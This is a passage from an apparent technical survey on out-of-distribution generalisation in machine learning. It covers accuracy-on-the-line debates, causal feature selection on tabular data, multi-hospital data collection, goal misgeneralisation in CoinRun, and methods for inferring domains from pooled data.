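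The trade-off on Camelyon17 describes what linear classifiers can do with these particular frozen features, not a limit on all models. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on this dataset add knowledge of the task and exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in their own experiments.

### A linear model with both patterns

Teney and colleagues show that a trade-off needs nothing more complicated than linear regression. In their model, each distribution $e$ (ID or OOD) follows

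$$y = \gamma^\top x_{\text{inv}} + \epsilon_{\text{inv}}, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y\,\mathbf{1} + \alpha^e \circ \epsilon_{\text{spu}}.$$

The invariant inputs $x_{\text{inv}}$ determine the target $y$ up to noise, in the same way in every distribution. Each spurious input is a noisy copy of the target, and $\alpha^e$ sets how noisy each copy is in distribution $e$ ($\circ$ is entry-by-entry multiplication). They prove that giving a fitted model one more spurious input lowers its ID error and, if the noise in that input changes enough between the distributions, raises its OOD error.

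The model can also produce a rising line. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2 + \epsilon$, where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\epsilon$ are independent and have variance 1. In the training data, the spurious input $s$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1. The table gives the expected squared errors of four least-squares models under a mild and a severe shift.

| Inputs used | ID error | OOD error, noise variance 2 | OOD error, noise variance 9 |
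|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x_1, s$ | 0.67 | 1.11 | 4.22 |
| $x_1, x_2, s$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

Adding $x_2$ always lowers both errors. Adding $s$ always lowers the ID error but raises the OOD error under the severe shift. Under that shift, OOD accuracy will therefore rise with ID accuracy if the models differ mainly in how well they have learned $x_2$, but fall as ID accuracy rises if they differ mainly in how much they use $s$. The slope of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy depends on which models the researchers trained as well as on the shift.

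### Noise and nuisance features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can together be enough to make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative. For linear classifiers, they prove a lower bound on OOD error and characterise the noise and nuisance features that make it large.

Putting weight on a nuisance feature can reduce a classifier's accuracy in a new domain without reducing it in the training domains. A linear classifier can fit a wrongly labelled example by putting weight on features that are unrelated to the label. Suppose it gives weight 1 to both a true signal of $+1$ or $-1$ and a nuisance feature. If the nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training domains, it almost never changes a decision there. In a new domain where the standard deviation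 is 1, the classifier gets 16% of the examples wrong.

A nuisance feature holds no information about the label, so a constraint that removed it would not, in principle, lower ID accuracy. A negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy across models therefore does not prove that raising OOD accuracy requires lowering ID accuracy. In practice it is harder to tell whether there is a real trade-off, because Sanyal and colleagues find that spurious features can also produce a negative correlation by overshadowing the more complex features that determine the label.

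### Can a benchmark with a rising line test robustness?

Some researchers instead attribute the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy to flawed benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the popular datasets contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses spurious features. If they are right, ERM's good results on these datasets are not evidence that spurious features are harmless.

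They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that ID and OOD accuracy no longer rise together when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a closely related condition in words. In the new data, either the correlation between the non-causal features and the label must reverse, or the signal in those features must become weak enough relative to their noise.

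In the linear example above, a spurious feature can become less reliable out of distribution and still be useful. With both invariant inputs in the model, adding $s$ raises the OOD error only if the noise variance of $s$ exceeds 3. At a variance of 2, $s$ is less reliable than it was in training, but a model that uses it still does better than one that doesn't, so models that use the spurious feature would score higher on a benchmark with this shift. Colored MNIST is designed so that using the spurious feature raises the OOD error.

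Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher ID accuracy also tended to have higher OOD accuracy. They list the few datasets they consider well specified and recommend that future benchmarks use natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb the usual correlations.

Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on its purpose. A dataset without harmful spurious features can't test whether a method ignores them. But if the purpose is to estimate how a model will do at a new hospital or camera, it is useful to find that ID and OOD accuracy rise together on real data, because this suggests that harmful spurious features may be uncommon there. Disqualifying every dataset that shows this pattern also risks circularity, since no such dataset could then count as evidence against the constrained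 methods.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) respond to the suggestion that such features are uncommon. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they argue that a rising line can be an artefact of averaging over dissimilar examples. Suppose one model has higher ID accuracy than another and is 5 points more accurate on 60% of the OOD examples, but 5 points less accurate on the other 40%. Its overall OOD accuracy is 1 point higher, so the average hides the loss on the 40%.

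Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches a test set for examples on which OOD accuracy does not rise with ID accuracy. Across widely used benchmarks, they found subsets, sometimes more than half of the standard OOD test set, where models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all of these subsets, given their size and the semantic similarities among their examples. Teney and colleagues mention a similar subset of CIFAR-10 images that Kaplun and colleagues had found earlier.

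These subsets show that a model with better average accuracy can do worse on identifiable kinds of input. A hospital that cares about overall accuracy at a new site would still choose the model with the higher ID accuracy, but one that has to avoid failures on particular kinds of patients might not.

### Causal features on tabular data

The studies discussed so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran a more direct test by training models with and without the features that are unsafe according to theory. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The columns have plain meanings, such as age or education, so Nastl and Hardt could consult published research, government sources and a medical practitioner about which ones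 cause the outcome.

They sorted the features as follows.

- Causal features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, together with features that plausibly affect the target or that may both affect it and be affected by it.
- Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target.

One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the domains. Of the 25 features, Nastl and Hardt classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The wider set has 17 and includes obesity and diet, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six features, such as hypertension and heart disease, are anti-causal.

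For each set of features, they tuned a range of standard learning methods, with 50 trials per method, and selected models by ID accuracy. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. The accuracy comparisons in the table hold to within the error bars.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest ID and OOD accuracy | 16 of 16 |
| The arguably causal set did at least as well as the causal set on both | 16 of 16 |
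| Causal features alone often led to little more than predicting the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Using all features gave a significantly smaller shift gap than the causal set | 7 of 16 |
| Shift gaps with all features and with the arguably causal set were indistinguishable | 15 of 16 |
| Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved OOD accuracy | 5 of 5 |

Removing the non-causal features thus lowered ID accuracy without raising OOD accuracy. The size of the drop varied considerably between tasks. The plotted ID accuracies lie within about one percentage point of each other on the diabetes task but span roughly ten points on an income-prediction task.

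The anti-causal result is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because the spurious feature in Arjovsky and colleagues' linear example is also an effect of the label. Nastl and Hardt found that adding anti-causal features to the other features helped on every task that had any, although models using only anti-causal features sometimes did extremely badly in the new domain.

Eight of the tasks had at least two training domains with enough data for invariance methods. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM, V-REx and three other causally motivated methods on these. None did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. On three of the eight, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked causal sets. IRM may have found roughly the same features, but Nastl and Hardt point out that the similar accuracy could also reflect poor predictions.

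One objection is that the causal sets leave out real causes. Nastl and Hardt classed only 5 of 7,491 features as causal for predicting deaths in hospital, so part of the lost accuracy must come from discarding relevant information that may well be stable. Using the wider set of 1,445 features partly meets this objection, and that set did not beat the full set either. Nastl and Hardt also added and removed single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. They improved on the full set's OOD accuracy in only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. They did so by leaving out the skill that the question tests, although that skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

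Model selection is a more serious limitation. Nastl and Hardt kept the models with the best ID accuracy, a practice that Teney and colleagues say hides trade-offs. They could have missed a model that used all features and had lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy. But missing it would have made the full feature set look worse than it is, and they applied the same rule to the causal sets, so it's not clear that the rule favoured either.

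Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory. In their simulations, as in those of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, causal features do better only under strong shifts, and they conclude that ordinary tabular data rarely meet the theory's assumptions. Their explanation for the success of the full set of features is that if the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one domain is also the best in every other, so it makes sense to approximate it with all the available features.

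Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues could answer that such datasets are the wrong ones for testing causal methods. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to proponents to provide real datasets on which the methods succeed. They suggest two candidates, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change of clinical information system.

### From a correlation to the effect of a constraint

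The models behind a rising line differ mostly in architecture, training time and amount of data. A constraint instead changes which features a model may use, and the line need not apply to that change. Suppose that every ERM model in the linear example uses $s$ and that the models differ only in whether they have learned $x_2$. Under the severe shift, learning $x_2$ lowers the ID error from 0.67 to 0.50 and the OOD error from 4.22 to 2.50. Removing $s$ from the better model doubles its ID error to 1.00 but cuts its OOD error from 2.50 to 1.00, whereas extending the line would give a higher OOD error.

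The line is more useful as a baseline. On the hypothetical line from the start of this section, an ERM model with 95% ID accuracy has 87.4% OOD accuracy, and one with 90% has 78.3%. Suppose a constraint lowers ID accuracy from 95% to 90% and the model scores 85% in the new domain. It is then 6.7 points more accurate there than an ERM model with the same ID accuracy, but still 2.4 points less accurate than the original ERM model. To improve OOD accuracy, the constraint would have to lift the model more than 9.1 points above the line. Most of the WILDS results look more like movement down a line, because both scores fell.

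If OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises across a set of models, some of them have lower ID and higher OOD accuracy than others. But identifying those models requires labelled data from the new domain, and a constraint computed on the training domains may not lead to them. On Camelyon17, for example, Teney and colleagues found classifiers that gained OOD accuracy as they lost ID accuracy, but in Koh and colleagues' experiments, CORAL did worse than ERM at the test hospital without losing any ID accuracy.

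## Data collection in practice: what several distributions take to obtain

Even a very large dataset may contain no differences that an invariance constraint can use. To be usable, a set of domains has to meet four requirements:

- Every domain needs labels. Unlabelled scans from another hospital reveal what its images look like, but not whether a feature has the same relation to disease there.
- Someone has to record which domain each example came from.
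- The label has to mean the same thing everywhere. If annotators in one country counted buffalo as cows, the animal's shape would have a different relation to the label there, and a constraint such as IRM would penalise a model for using it.
- The relation that will later mislead the model has to vary among the training domains.

The source of each example is easy to record during collection and hard to reconstruct later. The makers of MNIST discarded this information when they shuffled the NIST digits. Arjovsky and colleagues stress that such shuffling is something people choose to do when preparing data, not a property of how the data arise. The original Camelyon17 challenge put tumour slides from all five hospitals in both the training and the test set, so it did not measure accuracy at a new hospital. Koh and colleagues could later divide the same slides by hospital because each slide's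 hospital was still known.

### Variation in an unknown feature

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet because collectors usually don't know which feature is misleading. If they did, they could look for sources where it differs or remove it from the images. Instead, they tend to use sources that are easy to reach, which often share a country, a type of equipment or a working routine.

In satellite images used to estimate wealth in Kenya and Uganda, metal roofs tend to indicate richer households and thatched roofs poorer ones. Koh and colleagues note that in other countries metal roofs may indicate poorer households. If the training set covered only Kenya and Uganda, roof type could appear to be an invariant feature, and no constraint computed on those two countries would rule it out. Similarly, all five Camelyon17 hospitals are in the Netherlands, so a constraint computed on their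 data cannot detect that a model relies on a feature common to Dutch hospitals.

The training set for the wheat images in WILDS covers 18 photography sessions in five European countries, but 13 of them took place in France, all with handheld cameras. One French institute ran 12 of those, and two of its sessions were at the same site, a fortnight apart. In the test set, 11 of the 21 sessions used cameras mounted on tractors, which no training session used.

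Even the test results do not show which difference matters. Leaving local images out of the training set lowered accuracy by about 20 to 24 points for the four sessions in Kansas but hardly at all for the one in Canada, although all five used tractors. Koh and colleagues found that location had a large effect, but they could not separate the effects of the wheat variety, the camera and the other things that change with location.

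### How domains arise in WILDS

The number of training domains in WILDS ranges from three to almost 45,000, depending mostly on how the domains come about.

| Dataset | Training domains | What creates a domain | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGB-MolPCBA | 44,930 molecular scaffolds | Software groups molecules by structure | Laboratory tests |
| Py150 | Over 5,300 code repositories | Programmers publish code | The next word of the code itself |
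| Amazon | 5,008 reviewers | Customers write reviews | The customers' star ratings |
| iWildCam | Over 200 cameras | Ecologists install a camera | Identification of the animals |
| RxRx1 | 33 experimental batches | A laboratory repeats the experiment | The experimental plan |
| GlobalWheat | 18 sessions | A team photographs a field | Boxes around each wheat head |
| PovertyMap | 13 or 14 countries | A country carries out a survey | Household survey answers |
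| Camelyon17 | 3 hospitals | A hospital supplies tissue slides | Pathologists' outlines of tumours |

The Amazon figure comes from the description of the training set. The paper's overview lists only 2,586 reviewers for the whole dataset, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Domains are easy to obtain where people already create them for their own purposes. Code and reviews come with their author recorded and the label included, so adding another repository takes little more than a download. Grouping molecules by scaffold is also easy, but labelling them requires expensive laboratory tests.

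Each RxRx1 batch requires repeating the full experiment on four plates, each with 308 usable wells. Nearly every treatment appears once in each batch, so label frequencies barely differ between domains, which is rarely true of found data. A model that is not told the batch is therefore not forced into the errors that unequal frequencies cause. But each batch contains only one of four cell types, and the rarest occurs in just three of the 33 training batches, so a model has only three domains from which to learn how batches vary for that cell type.

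The cost of surveys limits PovertyMap. In most African countries, at least four years pass between nationally representative surveys of consumption or wealth. Seven countries had never run one or had not run one for more than a decade. The dataset covers 19,669 villages in 23 countries, which may differ systematically from the countries without surveys, where a model trained on the data would be most useful. To protect privacy, the survey organisers shift the recorded positions of urban locations by up to 2 km. This rarely changes which country an image is assigned to, but it would blur much smaller domains, such as neighbourhoods.

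Evaluation also requires domains held out from training. Camelyon17 has five hospitals, but one is used for model selection and another for the final test, which leaves three for training. Selection and testing take 29 of the 47 wheat sessions. A single test hospital may not be enough, since ERM's accuracy differed widely between Camelyon17's selection and test hospitals.

A dataset can have many examples from few sources. The 302,436 training images in Camelyon17 are small patches cut from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The original collection has 1,000 slides, but pathologists had outlined the tumours on only 50 of them. Adding patches from the same slides would enlarge the dataset without adding a hospital or a new way of staining tissue.

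### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

Koh and colleagues call testing on data from a different hospital the gold standard for medical models, but say it is not universal because data from several hospitals are hard to obtain. Privacy rules are one obstacle. In the United States, a hospital generally has to get patients' authorisation, obtain a waiver from a review board or remove identifying details before it can release records for research.

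For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues obtained such a waiver and assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. They trained pneumonia-detection networks on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and held out Indiana as an unseen domain. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

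| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The score of 0.931 for the network trained on both hospital systems is misleading. Within each system, this network did about as well as one trained on that system alone. It scored higher on the combined test set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH, so recognising the hospital was a good way to rank patients. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

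It is uncertain whether the second hospital system helped at Indiana, the unseen domain. The network trained on both systems had the highest score there, although it also had the largest shift gap of the three networks. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% interval for that score runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The network also had more training data than either of the others.

The data do not meet the requirement that labels mean the same thing everywhere. At Indiana, curators read the radiologists' reports and labelled the X-rays by hand. NIH used software with handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a language-processing model on 405 reports, and it labelled an X-ray positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this looser labelling standard may explain part of the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai,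 along with the many inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department. A constraint requiring the same relation between image and label everywhere would treat the difference in labelling standards as a difference in disease.

Because pneumonia rates differ between the hospitals, hiding the hospital from the model also limits its accuracy. With equal numbers of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, a classifier whose features reveal nothing about the hospital must mislabel at least 16.5% of them on average, by the same calculation as for the cow pictures. A rule that never diagnoses pneumonia mislabels 17.7%, so a classifier with fully invariant features could improve on it by at most 1.2 percentage points.

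### Two hospitals with the same or different disease rates

Zech and colleagues tested the effect of the disease rates directly. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from NIH and half from Mount Sinai. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two systems.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new data from both | AUC at Indiana |
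|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the label was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as on new data from the training hospitals. When the rates differed, its score rose at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, but their intervals are wide, so the fall is less certain than the lack of improvement. The total numbers of patients and hospitals stayed the same, so the difference comes from how the two training hospitals relate to the label. Sampling the data to equalise the rates removed the performance gap here without any invariance constraint.

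Choosing patients in this way requires knowing that the hospital is a misleading feature, which was easy to check in this case. A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

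There was also a less obvious division between departments within Mount Sinai. A network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. If a dataset had recorded only the hospital, these two sources would have counted as one domain.

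### More domains or more examples

Adding a domain usually also adds examples, so an improvement may come from either. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) separates the two effects on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The researchers held out one of each dataset's four domains and trained on either 60% of the images from the other three or a larger share from only two, keeping the total roughly equal. Average accuracy on the held-out domain was 66.5% with three training domains and 57.4% with two.

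This 9.1-point difference is much larger than the 1.7-point gap between the best and worst averages in DomainBed under selection by ID accuracy. Some of the difference may be specific to the training method, which builds extra classifiers for each source domain, so it has fewer of them with only two sources. The spoken-language experiments described earlier also kept the total fixed, but going from one recording condition to three raised accuracy on unseen conditions by only 2.3 points.

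Koh and colleagues' comparison on PovertyMap suggests that spreading a fixed number of examples over more domains need not reduce accuracy on the original ones. They trained one model on images from 13 or 14 countries and another on the same number of images from all 23, so the second had roughly 40% fewer images per country on average. In the original training countries, the correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.82 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. In the test countries, it rose from 0.78 to 0.83 overall and from 0.46 to 0.60 in rural areas. These increases do not measure generalisation to new countries, because the second model was trained on images from the test countries.

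Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives theoretical bounds in which the number of examples needed per domain is inversely proportional to the number of domains, so doubling the number of domains halves the examples needed from each and leaves the total unchanged. A collector whose main expense is labelling would therefore do better to take a few examples from each of many sources. This is harder when the main expense is gaining access to a source, as with hospitals.

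Other experiments add domains with no statement that the total amount of training data stays fixed. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) compares one, two and three source domains on PACS, Office-Home and a collection of digit datasets. It also tests six domains, where the extra ones are mixtures of real domains. The difference between test error and training error generally shrank as domains were added, but the results fluctuated when photographs were the test domain in PACS, and the number of domains mattered less when clip art was the test domain in Office-Home. The difference can also shrink because training error rises, so it is weaker evidence than accuracy on the unseen domain would be.

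More training domains also reduce the advantage of specialised methods over ordinary training (ERM). *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that adding domains improved results on noisy digits and darkened photographs and narrowed the lead of domain generalisation methods over ERM. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* (2018) finds the same on speech data with 40, 100, 200 and 1,000 training domains. Its method, which alters training inputs to imitate other domains, had its largest lead over ERM with 40. Specialised methods may therefore help most when there are few domains, although the theoretical guarantees for invariance constraints often require many domains.

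### Which domains to add

The choice of domains can matter as much as their number. *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) kept the number of training domains fixed and found that accuracy on the same test domain varied with the choice of training domains. Adding a domain whose style differed greatly from the test domain even lowered the accuracy of ERM and some domain generalisation methods. Someone collecting data can't easily apply this finding, because the test domain is unknown when collection begins.

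It may help to collect training data from both ends of the range over which the distributions vary. *Generalizing Across Domains via Cross-Gradient Training* tested rotated digits, holding out one angle at a time. The method could imitate the held-out angle when it lay between the training angles, but not when it was at either end of the range. This result covers only one method and a shift along a single known scale, and differences between hospitals seldom fall along such a scale.

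A small amount of data from the place where the model will be used can improve accuracy more than a large amount from elsewhere. Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten slides from the Camelyon17 test hospital into the training set, which enlarged that set by about 2%. Average accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although results varied widely between training runs. In RxRx1, they replaced part of the training data with images from the test batches, keeping the total the same, and accuracy rose from 29.9% to 39.8%. In both experiments the model trained on data from the test domain, which domain generalisation rules out, but a hospital that can label one of its own slides may not need to meet that condition.

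### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In a simulator, researchers can control how often a spurious feature fails. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to maximise a reward. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end.

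When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent still ran competently to the end and usually ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Moving right had earned the same reward as getting the coin in every training level, so training did not favour getting the coin over moving right.

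Training on many levels does not solve the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports training an agent on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin on the right. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that moved right at random, with occasional jumps, did so in about 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the way. The agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

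Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random position in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. The varied levels need not cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins throughout the level. Any distance between the coin and the end wall is enough for pursuing the two goals to earn different rewards.

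This is the clearest case in which a little well-chosen variation is enough, but the amount needed depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of informative levels in three maze tasks from 0.001% to 10%. In one task, agents given ordinary training learned the right goal when about 1% of levels were informative. In the other two, they needed about 10%.

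They also prove why training can fail when only a small share of levels is informative, meaning that pursuing the wrong goal lowers the reward there. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is informative. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward, it can produce this agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. With 1% informative levels, training has to come within 0.01 of the optimum to rule out this agent by its average reward.

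Training can use rare levels more efficiently by repeating those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In the task with cheese in a corner, these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were informative, while ordinary training failed. When no levels were informative, they worked only if the program could create informative ones by editing existing levels. Such editing requires a simulator and a reliable reward in the new levels, and people collecting hospital data have neither.

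None of these agents needed domain labels or an invariance constraint. A few exceptions suffice in CoinRun partly because the coin brings the reward every time, so an agent that pursues it loses no reward in ordinary levels. In Colored MNIST, exceptions are far more common, but ERM still produces a model that relies on colour because the noisy labels match colour more often than they match the digit. A few informative examples can correct a model only if the right feature predicts at least as well as the wrong one over the whole training set.

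## Experiments with substitutes for separately collected distributions

Pooled datasets often don't record which source each example came from, and collecting data from new sources may cost too much. Researchers have therefore tried to replace the missing domains by inferring them from the pooled data, generating artificial ones, annotating a few hundred examples in more detail, or starting from a network pretrained on very varied data.

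### Inferring domains from a model's mistakes

An ordinary model often relies on a spurious feature, so its mistakes can reveal which examples conflict with that feature. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use this to divide a pooled dataset into domains. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data with ERM.
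2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two domains so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or Group DRO, using the two inferred domains.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model predicts from colour. An ideal split puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one domain and the rest in the other. The agreement rates are then 100% and 0%, a much larger difference than between the original 80% and 90%. The digit still agrees with 75% of the labels in both domains, because the colour errors are independent of the digit.

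The table compares EIIL with ERM and with a method given the true domains or groups (IRM on Colored MNIST, Group DRO on the other two datasets).

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | True domains or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, training accuracy | 86.3% | 73.7% | 71.1% |
| Colored MNIST, test domain | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, average | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
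| CivilComments, average | 92.0% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 0.4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 18.4 points. Its lead over IRM on Colored MNIST was about as large as the variation between runs, so the inferred domains were at least as useful as the real ones but not clearly better.

EIIL works only if its reference model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST. With more than 20% noise, EIIL matched or exceeded IRM in the test domain. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, it failed, although ERM did well. With so little noise, an ERM reference model relies on the digit, so the digit appears unreliable across the inferred domains. EIIL worked at every noise level when they programmed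 the reference model to use colour, but this requires knowing the spurious feature.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) use a model's mistakes without imposing an invariance constraint. They train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it misclassifies. They then train a second model from scratch on the training set with each of those examples repeated many times. They have to stop training the first model early, because a network that has memorised its training data misclassifies none of it.

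On Waterbirds, the worst group for ERM is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of the training data. The first model misclassified 87.5% of them, and they made up 19.1% of all the examples it misclassified. Repeating the misclassified examples therefore brings the training data closer to a balanced mix.

The next table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The CelebA task is to detect blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the dataset are men.

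| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Group DRO did better on both measures on the first three datasets, so knowing the groups during training raised worst-group accuracy further and reduced the loss of average accuracy.

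### The group labels used for tuning

Neither method uses group labels to train the model, but the reported successes depend on them for model selection. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose all settings, including ERM's, by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The 62.5% is close to the 60.3% that Creager and colleagues report for ERM, and the 40.6% is below ERM's 47.2% in the table.

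Creager and colleagues also tuned every method on CivilComments by worst-group validation accuracy. Elsewhere they reused settings from earlier papers when they could. The earlier researchers had used some validation samples to find those settings, so Creager and colleagues describe their results as an optimistic view of what invariant learning can do.

The number of group labels can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though accuracy was 76.0% with half as many. Knowing what to label is harder because, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to be aware of the spurious correlation before they can define the groups.

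### Why pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this dependence on outside information is unavoidable. Their example has two features, which correspond to the digit and the colour in Colored MNIST. The pooled data contain the following combinations.

| Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
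| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

Two different pairs of domains, mixed in equal parts, produce exactly these shares:

- The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The digit is the invariant feature.
- Colour agrees 85% of the time in both domains, while the digit agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is the invariant feature.

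Pooled data alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because the two pooled distributions are identical. Any rule a learner uses to choose a feature from this data will make the same choice in both cases and be wrong in one, and more data would not help. With domain labels, the two cases are easy to tell apart.

Colored MNIST is an image version of the first case, and Lin and colleagues built a variant of it for the second. In both test domains, the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

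| Method | Domain labels | Test accuracy, digit invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL succeeds on the first dataset because it treats whatever ERM relies on as spurious. On the second, ERM relies mostly on colour, which is the correct feature, and EIIL discards it. EIIL is also less accurate than ERM in the training domains there, at 74.0% against 86.3%. ERM has the opposite bias, keeping the feature that EIIL discards, and fails on the first dataset. Only IRM, which receives the domain labels, does well on both.

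The general theorem extends the example by showing that, for any pooled distribution in which the spurious features are related to the label, a different choice of invariant and spurious features can generate the same distribution. Methods that infer domains can still work on real data, but their success depends on an assumption about which features are spurious that no one can confirm from the pooled data.

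### Side information in place of domain labels

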